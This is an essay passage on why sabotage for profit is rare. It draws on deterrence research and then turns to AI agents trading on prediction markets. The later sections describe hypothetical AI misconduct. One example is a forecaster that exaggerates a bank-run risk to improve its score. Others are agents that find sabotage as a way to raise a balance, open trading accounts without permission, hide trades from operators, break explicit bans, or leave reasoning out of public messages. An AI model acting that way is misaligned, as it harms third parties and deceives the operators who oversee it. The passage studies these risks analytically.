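Researchers have tested p and L separately. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed two decades of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police numbers and to the availability of decent legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sentences. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached a similar view. In *Deterrence*, he set aside the oldest studies, which compared crime and imprisonment across states, because they can't show whether punishment reduces crime or crime changes punishment.

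He gives more weight to situations where the penalty changes abruptly for some people and not for others. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction brought at least 25 years in prison. Helland and Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions to people who had one and had been tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were similar in age, race and time already served. Arrest rates were about 20 percent lower among those facing the third strike, so the threat had some effect. But the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

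Other increases in severity had no measurable effect. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with criminal records, who then faced much longer sentences. Raphael and Ludwig found no sign of deterrence when they compared gun homicides there with those in cities that had followed similar trends, or when they compared adult with juvenile arrests within Richmond.

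Turning 18 provides another test, because Florida courts punish adults much more heavily than juveniles. Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at that birthday and found one so small it could easily have been chance. Hjalmarsson found in a national survey that young men noticed the change. When they legally became adults, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but their reported offending did not clearly change.

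An Italian study found evidence to the contrary among prisoners released early with the rest of their sentences suspended. Those who reoffended risked having to serve the remainder, and each 10 percent increase in that remainder was associated with 7.4 percent fewer new convictions. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that reviewed the research, notes an explanation other than deterrence. The prisoners with more time left to serve had also spent less time in overcrowded prisons, and the extra time there may have made the others more likely to reoffend.

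The evidence on policing is more consistent. In one randomised experiment, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled police patrols at some of a city's most crime-ridden places and left patrols unchanged at others. Calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent at the places with extra patrols. Of nine evaluations of similar schemes, seven found significant reductions, and crime did not simply move to nearby areas.

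Terrorism alerts created a natural experiment on policing in Washington. Between March 2002 and July 2003, the national alert level rose to "high" four times, and each time the city put more officers around the Mall, by some accounts 50 percent more. Klick and Tabarrok found that crime there fell significantly on those days. The alerts had nothing to do with local crime, so the drop is stronger evidence that extra officers reduce crime than it would be if the city had sent them in response to a crime wave.

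Nagin's conclusion is narrower than the common claim that certain punishment deters crime better than severe punishment. Punishment comes only after arrest, prosecution and conviction, and nearly all of the evidence concerns arrest. Even in that evidence, the deterrent effect seems to come from officers whose presence stops a crime from happening. He found little evidence that faster responses or better detective work after a crime raise the risk of arrest by much.

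The chance of arrest can matter more to offenders than the sentence, even if they don't enjoy risk. Someone who is arrested can lose a job, a marriage or a reputation, whatever the court later decides. If those losses are equivalent to $300,000 and the sentence to another $100,000, doubling the chance of arrest doubles the expected loss, while doubling the sentence raises it by only a quarter.

People also tend to care less about the distant future. If someone gives each further year in prison 20 percent less weight than the one before, a ten-year sentence counts as about 4.5 years at full weight, and a twenty-year sentence as about 4.9. The second decade therefore adds hardly any deterrence.

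Even a certain punishment has to be unpleasant enough to deter people. In a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, Weisburd and colleagues found that the imminent threat of even a short stay in jail made people much more likely to pay. Jail was nearly certain for those who refused, so the trial supports the view that certain punishment deters, but an equally certain reprimand would probably have had less effect.

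### A fine that made people later

A small penalty can even increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published an experiment in ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay with the children when parents arrived late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for each child picked up more than ten minutes late, while the other four charged nothing.

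Lateness at the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at almost twice its original level. The centres abolished the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents kept arriving as late as they had under the fine. Lateness at the four other centres did not change much.

In the inequality, the fine increased L slightly, with p close to one because a teacher would almost certainly notice a late parent. But it seems to have reduced S, the guilt, by more. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now think of themselves as paying for her time. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt: parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and they inferred from the fine of 10 shekels that it was nothing terrible.

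Neither explanation applies to planting a bomb, since nobody would regard a 14-year sentence as a permit fee. They are more relevant to cheap and apparently harmless ways of winning a bet. If exchanges and regulators routinely imposed fines as small as the one George Santos paid, traders might come to regard them as fees, though they would be less likely to see a trading ban like his that way.

### From street crime to planned sabotage

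Most of this research concerns robbers, car thieves and drug dealers, many of them young and acting on impulse, but sabotage for profit takes planning. The Dortmund bomber decided on his attack about six months before carrying it out, so he had ample time to consider the risk of prison. In theory, a planner should respond more to both p and L than someone who steals an unlocked car on impulse.

The closest evidence comes from insider traders, who also plan their crimes and want money. According to Patel and Putniņš, the SEC's rewards for whistleblowers roughly tripled the chance of prosecution for trading ahead of earnings announcements. The estimated share of announcements with illegal trading fell from over 10 percent to below 5. This fits the view that a higher chance of being caught deters planned financial crime too. But the change came soon after the arrest of the hedge fund manager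 Raj Rajaratnam. His arrest began an "unprecedented campaign" against insider trading, according to the research abstract in Quantpedia's *How Common is Insider Trading?*, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the rewards.

The evidence on patrols applies less well to sabotage. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery rose sharply, but crimes like fraud, which officers on the street do little to prevent, were less affected. Patrols would not have stopped Duronio from installing code on his employer's computers. A company's nearest equivalents to patrols are probably guards, restricted access and colleagues who check each other's work, but the policing experiments did not test any of these.

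First offenders also have more to lose from an arrest. Repeat offenders have already suffered much of the informal harm of having a criminal record, as Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) notes in a summary of Chalfin and McCrary's review. Arrest should therefore be a stronger deterrent for an engineer or a trader with a clean record than for the habitual offenders in many of the sentencing studies. Mark Barnett, who plotted to bomb Target stores after earlier convictions for violent crimes, had much less standing to lose.

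What people believe about the chance of being caught, p, matters more than its true value. A review of research on perceived risk published by NSI (2024) finds that people's estimates of their risk of punishment often, though not always, affect how much they break rules. Mapping Ignorance adds that people tend to overestimate how likely rare events are, so a small chance of arrest may deter people more than its size warrants. News coverage probably strengthens this effect for sabotage, because the public hears about saboteurs only after the police have caught them.

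Another reason to think that measured detection rates understate the risk for an ordinary person is that they cover only people who went ahead. Nagin points out that arrests per reported crime don't measure the risk in opportunities that people passed up because it looked too high. The only employee with a key to the laboratory would be the first suspect if someone contaminated a batch, so he never tries, and the statistics leave out his very high p.

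Sabotage is too rare for studies of it to settle these questions. If one case a year came to light and a new law cut that by 20 percent, researchers would need roughly 350 years of records from before the law and 350 from after it to have a good chance of detecting the change. So claims about what deters saboteurs will have to rest on comparisons with other crimes.

A comparison with insider trading suggests that the law is only part of the explanation. Insider trading can bring 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine, yet people still do it before an estimated one takeover in five, or about 1,300 American takeovers in 21 years. Only three convictions are known for trying to profit from sabotage in the fifteen years from Duronio's attack to the Dortmund bombing. A saboteur may be two to five times as likely to be caught as an insider, and his sentence is often longer. That would make sabotage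 rarer, but it seems unlikely to explain a difference of several hundredfold. An insider already has the information and only needs to place an order, while a saboteur has to find a way to do the damage and be willing to do it.

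## Accomplices, conscience and who has the means

Someone who can't do the damage himself needs help, which adds to C in the inequality, the cost of the attempt. Even someone who can do it himself may be unwilling because of S, the guilt and the loss of standing with other people. Either problem can stop a scheme before the police hear of it.

### The arithmetic of a shared secret

Suppose each person who knows about a plot keeps quiet with probability 0.9, whatever the others do. Two people then keep the secret with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, five with probability 0.59 and ten with probability 0.35.

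More people know about a plot than take part in it, because a saboteur has to describe the job to candidates who may turn it down. If one in four accepts, he has to ask about eight people to find two accomplices, and the plot stays secret with probability 0.43. The six who refused may be especially likely to talk, since they have committed no crime and gain nothing by staying silent. A candidate may also already be working for the police. Mark Barnett, for example, tried to hire an informant for his attack on Target.

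A willing accomplice can demand more money after the bet has paid off, and the saboteur can't ask a court to enforce the original deal. The accomplice can also buy put options for himself, which raises the price the saboteur pays and gives investigators a second odd trade to find.

A secret also has to last. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled a conspiracy of N people in which each has a small chance r of exposing it in any year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that it has come to light after t years is

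1 − e^(−t[1 − (1 − r)^N])

Grimes estimated r from three scandals. The US surveillance programme PRISM stayed secret for about six years in an agency of 30,000 people, which implies an r of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which doctors left black men's syphilis untreated, gave nearly the same figure. A scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the FBI, which had about 500 forensic staff, gave 245 in a million. Even at the lowest rate, a conspiracy of about 2,500 people has a 5 percent chance of exposure within five years.

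Under the model, small plots are much less likely to be exposed. Even at the highest of the three rates, five people have only about a 1 percent chance of exposure in ten years. That is hard to believe of five people planning a bombing, and the figure is low partly because Grimes chose numbers that favoured the conspirators when he estimated r. He counted everyone who worked at the surveillance agency as a keeper of the secret. If only 300 of the 30,000 had known about PRISM, r would be 100 times higher. Grimes acknowledges that r could also be too high, because he could use only scandals that had come to light. The model is a reasonable argument against secrets that need hundreds of thousands of keepers, but it is of little use for estimating the risk of exposure for a gang of five.

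Both calculations assume that people decide independently. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, states this assumption openly. Real conspirators often share a boss, a loyalty or a fear. Suppose each of the five still keeps quiet with probability 0.9. If they either all talk or all stay silent, the secret survives with probability 0.9 instead of 0.59. If at most one of them ever talks, it survives with probability only 0.5.

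Threats are one reason everyone may stay silent. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020), which models whistleblowing as a game, points out that a leak succeeds only if the reporter who receives it can stand up to the wrongdoer. If the wrongdoer can intimidate every reporter, ten potential whistleblowers are hardly more dangerous to him than one.

Accomplices are also more likely to betray a conspiracy if they would lose little and gain much by exposing it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* sets out the view of the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls such conspiracies "defectible". Governments can make conspiracies more defectible by rewarding whistleblowers, or by giving immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel who confesses. This immunity also gives each member reason to worry that another will confess first. Barnett's plot was highly defectible, because he was offering $10,000 for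 work that could have put his accomplice in prison for decades.

### Who exposes secret wrongdoing

Frauds against employers provide the largest body of evidence on how secrets come out. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the cases, and 55 percent of those tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of all cases. Confessions exposed only about 1 percent.

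Many of these employees were probably bystanders who noticed something odd rather than accomplices who changed their minds, so a fraudster at work has to worry about people who never agreed to keep his secret.

Fear of betrayal did not stop people from working together. Two or more offenders took part in 49 percent of the fraud cases, and three or more in 31 percent. The median loss was $324,000 with three or more offenders and $55,000 with one. Large groups may be over-represented, because they are easier to catch or because employers investigate large losses more thoroughly. Even so, hundreds of groups took the risk. Unlike most saboteurs, these colleagues already knew whom they could trust and could hide a fraud among ordinary invoices.

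No single group exposes most of the fraud at large American companies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees revealed 19 percent of cases, industry regulators 16 percent, the media and auditors 14 percent each, and the SEC only 6 percent. In a later version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues (2009) explain the pattern partly by who has access to information and who gains money or reputation by using it. Access also seems to matter among the whistleblowers studied in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026). At least 90 percent of them worked for the organisation they exposed, and about 80 percent of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives.

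A lone saboteur avoids most of these dangers, but he has to supply everything himself. As an invented example, suppose one person in 1,000 could do the damage, one in 100 knows enough about options to profit from it, and one in 1,000 is willing. If these traits are unrelated, one person in 100 million has all three, or two or three people in a country with 250 million adults. Many more people have one or two of the traits, but the crime can stay rare if they can't find accomplices they trust to supply the rest.

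### Money that people leave on the table

In ordinary life, it is hard to tell whether someone behaves well out of conscience or fear. Economists separate the two with an experiment in which nobody can be caught. Each participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives money in proportion to it. The experimenter can't tell whether any one report is true, but knows that a large honest group would report each number about a sixth of the time.

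*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled 90 studies of this type, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. If the die pays $1 per spot, honest people make $3.50 on average and someone who always claims a six makes $6. Participants averaged the equivalent of about $4.10, so they gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Higher stakes made almost no difference, though no one could gain more than about $50 by lying.

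This average may come from a minority who cheated as much as they could, since it would be the same if 23 percent of people always claimed a six and everyone else told the truth. The actual reports don't quite fit that pattern, because people claimed too many fives as well as too many sixes, so some seem to have lied without claiming the maximum.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people hold back from lying. Participants exaggerated less when a computer recorded the true draw, which let the researchers see who had lied. In another test, when the researchers raised the share of winning draws in an urn from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who falsely claimed a win rose by almost 30 percentage points. A false claim is less suspicious when most people really do win. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest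 and to look honest.

The urn result helps explain why people cheat on some bets more than others. Pitchers throw balls all the time, so a pitcher who throws one on purpose can keep his reputation. When an outcome often happens by chance, both S and the risk of being caught are lower.

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested honesty outside the laboratory by having assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at the front desks of banks, museums, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries. Staff emailed the supposed owner within 100 days for 40 percent of the wallets that contained no money and 51 percent of those that contained $13.45. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried $94.15, the rates were 46 percent with no money, 61 percent with $13.45 and 72 percent with $94.15.

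Fear of being caught doesn't seem to explain this pattern, because security cameras and the presence of other people made no meaningful difference to it. Staff were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that also held a key, which was useless to them but valuable to the owner, so some of them were probably thinking of the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

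The wallet results suggest that S can grow with the prize, sometimes faster than the prize itself. If so, a bigger profit will not always produce more offenders. On average, a group of 299 people predicted that the American reporting rate would fall from 73 percent with no money to 55 percent with $94.15, and 279 leading economists predicted a slight fall. Only 18 percent of the first group and 29 percent of the economists correctly predicted a rise. Anyone who overestimates other people's greed in this way will also expect more sabotage than there is, which may partly explain why its rarity seems puzzling.

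The setting probably encouraged honesty. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site at the University of Texas, notes that the assistant appeared to have already decided not to keep the wallet, and the staff may have followed that example. They were also at work, where looking after lost property may have been part of the job.

### From small lies to grave harm

Neither set of experiments put anyone in danger or offered as much as $100. Most people who won't lie for $5 wouldn't maim someone for $5 either, because the victim's suffering would add greatly to S. But the Dortmund bomber hoped to make up to €500,000, about 10,000 times the largest gain in the die-roll studies. No experiment has shown how many people would refuse to harm someone for that much money.

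Averages also reveal little about rare exceptions. Suppose researchers offered 44,390 people a fortune to maim a stranger, and everyone refused. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as one in 15,000, or nearly 17,000 people in a country with 250 million adults.

The experiments are a better guide to bets that people can rig without obvious harm. Warming a thermometer or staying away from a speech is much more like misreporting a die roll than planting a bomb. The experiments suggest that conscience restrains many people from such acts, but that a sizeable minority will cheat. Markets should attract more of that minority than the laboratory did, because a dishonest bettor can look for a contract he knows how to rig, whereas Abeler and colleagues left out studies in which people could choose whether to take part after learning the rules.

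### Careers, education and the means to do harm

Society would need to rely less on conscience if the people willing to do grave harm were seldom able to. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument about mass murder in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he writes that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lack the skill. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner the biologist's abilities.

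He mentions exceptions, including Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. He also concedes that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict his argument. He answers that if an attack takes skill, those who succeed will be skilled even if skilled people are less likely to want to attack.

In a hypothetical population with 100,000 skilled people, one in 1,000 of them wants to carry out an attack and 20 percent of those succeed, which makes 20 successful attackers. Among the other 900,000 people, who are unskilled, one in 500 wants to, but only 0.5 percent of those succeed, which makes nine. More than two-thirds of the successful attackers are skilled, although skilled people are only half as likely to have the motive. If AI raised the success rate of the unskilled to 20 percent, 360 of them would succeed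 instead of nine.

This reconciles Amodei's claim with the education of known terrorists, but it doesn't show the claim is true. The same pattern would appear if skilled people were as likely as others to have the motive, or more likely. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to study people who wanted to attack and failed or gave up, and such people are much harder to find.

White-collar crime is stronger evidence against the idea that a good career keeps people honest. In ACFE's cases, 62 percent of the offenders had a university degree, and 88 percent had never been charged with or convicted of fraud. Owners and executives, whose careers had given them access to more money, committed 16 percent of the frauds and caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. A good job didn't always remove the motive either, since 39 percent of all offenders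 were living beyond their means and 29 percent had financial difficulties.

ACFE's figures show that many people with a degree, a senior job and a clean record will risk all three for money. If such people still hardly ever plant bombs, fear for their careers can't be the only reason. Conscience probably explains much of the difference, because an embezzler can tell himself that he is only borrowing, and a bomber has no comparable excuse. The figures don't show that educated people are more dishonest, since ACFE has no comparison group of honest employees and people who handle a company's money are more likely than average to have degrees.

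Sabotage for profit differs from the attacks that worry Amodei in two ways. First, nearly everyone would like more money, while very few people want to kill as many strangers as possible, so the rarity of saboteurs depends more heavily on S. Second, crude sabotage takes little skill. The Dortmund bomber was an electrician, and his steady income doesn't fit the picture of a loner with nothing to lose.

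The known saboteurs understood bombs and code better than markets, so AI could help most with the financial side, by finding a fragile company and placing the bets discreetly. It could also do work that would otherwise need a human accomplice, unless it refused or reported the saboteur.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that bad actors may not use the abilities AI gives them. Preparing a biological attack could take months, even with step-by-step help, and most disturbed people may lack the patience. He considers this "very flimsy protection". It protects even less against people who want money, since the Dortmund bomber worked on his plan for about six months.

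### Schemes that people never consider

The inequality describes someone who has thought of sabotage and is working out whether it pays. Perhaps most people never think of it. Someone who buys a put option usually asks whether the share price will fall, and it may never occur to him that he could make it fall.

Some evidence supports this explanation. The Dortmund bomber testified that he got his idea from watching the news. Amodei notes that methods of murder spread almost like fads. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, although no new technology caused the change. If violent people mostly copy each other, a crime with few famous examples could remain rare even if it paid well.

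On this view, publicity should produce imitators, and sabotage for profit has had plenty of publicity. In the James Bond film *Casino Royale* (2006), the villain bets against an aircraft company and sends a man to blow up its new airliner. News organisations around the world covered the Dortmund case, but no wave of similar prosecutions is known to have followed. This is weak evidence, because people can remember a crime from the news without ever considering doing the same. Still, it suggests that other restraints hold back most people who know about the scheme.

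People quickly think of cheating when it is easy. Dai and colleagues counted hundreds of accounts that manipulated Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract within two months of its launch. The account owners were active traders looking for any advantage, and pushing a price for ten seconds injures nobody. People may not look for profit in acts they would find repugnant or impossible. If so, their failure to consider sabotage results partly from conscience and lack of means, and is not a wholly separate restraint.

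An AI agent might search through many more ways of raising an account balance than a person would, so it would be likely to come across sabotage. Only the other restraints could then stop it.

The die-roll studies show that conscience can restrain people even when they have thought of cheating. Every participant knew that reporting a higher number paid more and could see that nobody would check, so lying was the obvious way to make money. Participants still left most of the possible gain unclaimed.

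## What could give an AI agent a stake in an outcome

The people who rolled dice for money already wanted money. An AI agent has no living expenses, so a bet can tempt it only if something makes it prefer winning. That could be the task its operator sets, its training, or a goal of its own that money would serve. Without any of these, G in the inequality is zero for the agent, and it has no reason to cause the outcome.

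### A task that pays

The simplest way to give an agent a stake is to tell it to make money. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on recorded data from four sets of Kalshi contracts. Its instructions set the objective, "Maximize profit by trading binary event contracts", and explained prices, fees and the size of bets. The events were already over, so the model could not affect them. The model lost $110.62 of its $4,000, while a program that traded at random lost $5.13.

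An objective like this makes no distinction between forecasting an event and causing it. A contract pays the same either way.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and had them trade on Polymarket as well from 9 February. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and a list of its holdings, and could then search the web, write notes for later and place orders. All six lost money on Kalshi, between 16.0 and 30.8 percent, and their average loss on Polymarket was 1.1 percent. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made 6 percent on Polymarket in three days, but with simulated money and over too short a period to tell skill from luck.

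These agents had almost no means of sabotage, since they could not run programs or send messages. They could put no more than 15 percent of an account into one market, and Zhang and colleagues judged their bets too small to influence prices. Some of the available Kalshi contracts concerned rankings of AI models, in which the agents' own developers compete. An agent with an email account and permission to run code might have found ways to influence a few of those rankings.

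*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a smaller live trial on Polymarket in which an agent decided 59 times to open a bet. Of these decisions, 44 passed checks such as whether enough people were trading the contract and whether its settlement rule was clear.

Ordinary investors now use trading agents too. Robinhood (2026), an American broker, counted more than 150,000 customers who had opened accounts for AI agents between May and late September. This number comes from a product announcement and doesn't show how many accounts are active or how much they trade. Robinhood also announced its own agents, which can spend only the money in a dedicated account and need the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. Such limits cover only what an agent does with the account, so if a customer connects an agent that can also send email and run code, the broker can't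 control how it uses those abilities.

Public, another broker, gives its agents much less freedom. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, reports that the AI turns a customer's request into fixed rules, which run as ordinary code once the customer approves them. Such an agent can't discover sabotage as a way to profit, because it no longer looks for new methods once it starts trading.

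AI agents' share of all trading is harder to measure, because an exchange's records show the orders but not what produced them. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) examined every trade on Polymarket from September 2025 to mid-August 2026. It counted an account as machine-run if, in some month, the account placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. These accounts were only 0.5 percent of the total, but they made 63 percent of the trades and accounted for 28 percent of the money. When a contract had less than 15 minutes left to run, their share of the money was 55 percent. Bitquery sells blockchain data, but it explains its method in enough detail for others to repeat the count.

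BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports a much larger estimate by Bloomberg, in which bots made up 5 percent of accounts and 75 percent of the volume. The estimates probably differ partly because they define bots differently. Bitquery's own figure for bots' share of the money rises from 28 to 44 percent under a looser test based on completed trades.

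Neither estimate measures how many of the machines are AI agents. A program that buys whenever a price drops below 40 cents is a bot, but it can't devise a scheme that its author didn't program. Bitquery's test would also miss agents like the six in *Prediction Arena*, because they waited at least 15 minutes between decisions. AI agents could therefore account for well below 28 percent of the trading, and Bitquery may attribute some of their trades to people.

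Among accounts that traded contracts opening and settling between 11 and 19 August 2026, 34 percent of the machine-run ones made a profit, compared with 38 percent of the others. An agent that can't beat the market by forecasting must find another way to make the profit demanded of it, so poor returns from honest trading make manipulation relatively more attractive.

### A forecaster that makes events predictable

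A developer can also give an AI system a stake in events without involving any money, by rewarding it for accurate forecasts. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, its loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero when p = q, so a forecaster that can't affect q does best by reporting it honestly. Scores with this property are called "proper". The second term is the loss that remains after an honest forecast, and it is largest when the event is hardest to predict. An honest forecast of an event with probability 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25. If the forecaster raises that probability to 0.9 and reports 0.9, its expected loss falls to 0.09.

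Lowering the probability to 0.1 works equally well. This forecaster gains if either result becomes more certain, whereas someone who has bought an event contract needs one particular result.

The theory of scoring rules long assumed that forecasters can't influence the events they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly. Researchers call a forecast "performative" if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts.

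Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the AI forecasts a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run, readers' reactions make that the actual probability. These forecasts are called fixed points, and the paper treats them as the honest answers. Under the Brier score, the expected loss is 0.24 at 60 percent and 0.09 at the other two. But the AI can score better than any honest answer by announcing that a run is certain, because readers' reactions then make a run 94.6 percent likely and the expected loss is only 0.054. An AI that cared only about its score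 would therefore exaggerate the danger and help to cause the run.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem affects every strictly proper score, not just the Brier score. A score is strictly proper if only an honest forecast maximises it when forecasts don't influence the outcome. For every such score, there are situations where the only honest forecast is not the best-scoring one. They also showed that, under fairly broad conditions, a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never the best-scoring forecast.

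When a forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the distortion can be modest. Suppose 80 percent is the honest forecast, and each percentage point added to it raises the true probability by 0.2 points. The best-scoring forecast is then 90 percent, which makes the true probability 82 percent. Forecasting 90 percent instead of 80 lowers the expected loss only from 0.16 to 0.154, so even a small reason to be honest could outweigh the gain.

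### Remedies for self-serving forecasts

One remedy is to change the scoring rule. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model. His result covers yes-or-no questions and particular kinds of influence. Oesterheld and colleagues found a more general solution, also for yes-or-no questions. If the designer knows an upper limit on how strongly forecasts affect the event, she can choose a rule under which the forecast with the highest expected score is as close to honest as she likes.

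The scores that achieve this are impractical because they must penalise mistakes at some probabilities exponentially more than at others. The paper compares this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy at probabilities near two-thirds but a few cents near one-half. An AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever the penalties were small. When a question has three or more possible answers, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. The forecaster may also prefer one honest answer to another. In the bank example, it could prefer a likely run to an unlikely one.

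Another remedy is to change how the forecaster is trained. At each step, the developer treats the event's current probability as fixed, adjusts the forecast towards it and publishes the new forecast. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50 percent moves down to 10, and one that starts at 70 percent moves up to 90. The forecaster has no reason to exaggerate because the procedure never rewards it for changing the probability. But a forecaster that starts at 70 percent would still make a bank run likely.

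A developer could also ask about a hypothetical world that the forecast can't influence. This removes the incentive, but the answer is less useful in the real world, where people will read the forecast and react to it. Using many forecasters also helps. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model of a prediction market, the price is close to an honest forecast if each trader has little weight. A large agent trading in a thin market would not meet that condition.

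These remedies concern influence through the forecast itself. An agent that can send messages, place orders or run code could keep its forecast secret and still act to make it come true.

The results are theorems and simulations about a forecaster that maximises its score, and real training may not produce such a forecaster. Training a model on past events never rewards influence, because its forecasts can't change those events. The risk is greater when the reward depends on events that happen after people have seen the forecast or after the agent has acted. Even then, the model might learn only to weigh evidence carefully, and not to make the world more predictable.

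### A goal of its own

An agent could also have a goal that nobody gave it on purpose. Developers train models by rewarding results, and a model may learn to pursue something that happened to go along with those results. Money would help with many such goals because it can buy computing time, services and people's labour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with different final goals have reason to seek many of the same resources. For example, an agent intent on finishing a project that its operator had cancelled could use the winnings from a bet to rent servers, so it would have a stake in the bet even though nobody had asked it to trade.

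Money would be useful to an agent with such goals, but the argument doesn't show that today's agents have them. An agent that stops when its task ends has little use for a bank balance. This objection is weaker for agents that keep records from one session to the next, as the six in *Prediction Arena* did. On Polymarket they could also write plans for later trading.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) provides some evidence that AI agents planned poorly. Groups of three agents traded on yes-or-no questions, with each agent holding part of the answer, and could post public messages. An agent that planned ahead would keep its information secret until its last chance to trade. Instead, the agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when every market lasted nine rounds. Galanis concludes that they were matching a familiar pattern rather than carrying out a plan. The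 main experiment used mostly small models from 2025 and earlier, so it is a poor guide to what the strongest models could do in late 2026.

An agent with its own goal would commit sabotage only if it also preferred that to other ways of getting money, such as paid work or ordinary theft. If its operator caught it, it could lose access to everything it needed for that goal. G is positive because money is useful to the agent, but whether the agent commits sabotage depends on the rest of the inequality, as it does for humans.

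### Who wants the sabotage

Suppose an event contract pays $1 if a certain website goes down this week, and an AI agent has the skill to take it down.

- An agent ordered to sabotage has an operator who tells it to buy the contract and attack the site. The operator wants the profit.
- An agent that finds sabotage as a means has an operator who asks only for a higher account balance. While looking for trades, it works out that attacking the site would make the contract pay. The operator may never have considered this and may be horrified by it.
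- An agent acting for itself might have the job of maintaining a company's servers. It opens a trading account without permission, attacks the site and keeps the winnings for a purpose its operator does not share.

The forecaster in the bank example can be either of the last two. If its operator asked for accurate forecasts, it causes the run as a means to that ordinary goal. If training has left it preferring predictable events even when its operator asks for something else, it causes the run to satisfy its own preference.

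The threat of prison can still deter an operator from ordering an attack. An operator who does not want sabotage can forbid it. That should be enough if the agent treats the ban as part of its task, but agents have broken explicit rules in tests. A ban is less effective against an agent pursuing its own goal, because the agent still has that goal and has a reason to hide its trades from both its operator and the police.

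Sabotage as a means deserves the most attention because thousands of people are already giving agents the kind of task that could lead to it. Galanis found a mild example of agents using tactics nobody had asked for. In 99 percent of the markets, the agents' public messages were on average much shorter than their private notes and left out much of their reasoning. Telling them to think strategically made no difference. Traders normally keep information from rivals, and a short message is not necessarily deceptive, so this is only weak evidence that agents would break rules for profit.

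None of the studies or platform figures above documents an AI agent causing an outcome it had bet on. They can't rule it out either, because the experiments gave agents few ways to affect events, and Bitquery measured only the timing and size of trades. The closest documented case is the manipulation of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. Software probably placed many of the last-second orders, because much of the trading in short contracts is automated. But Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators by their profits, which don't show whether a person chose the tactic and wrote a program to carry it out, or an AI agent devised it while trying to make money.

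## Legal punishment when the actor is an AI agent

If an AI agent devised some of those last-second Bitcoin trades, no court could punish it for them. The agent has no years of life to lose in prison and legally owns no money to pay a fine. According to Solicitors Journal, in most countries only humans, companies and other bodies that the law recognises as persons can own property, owe a duty or be sued. Disgrace works no better, because an operator can run the same software under a new name the next day. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) calls agents "de facto" subjects of law, meaning that their actions can comply with a rule or break it, whether or not anyone can be held liable.

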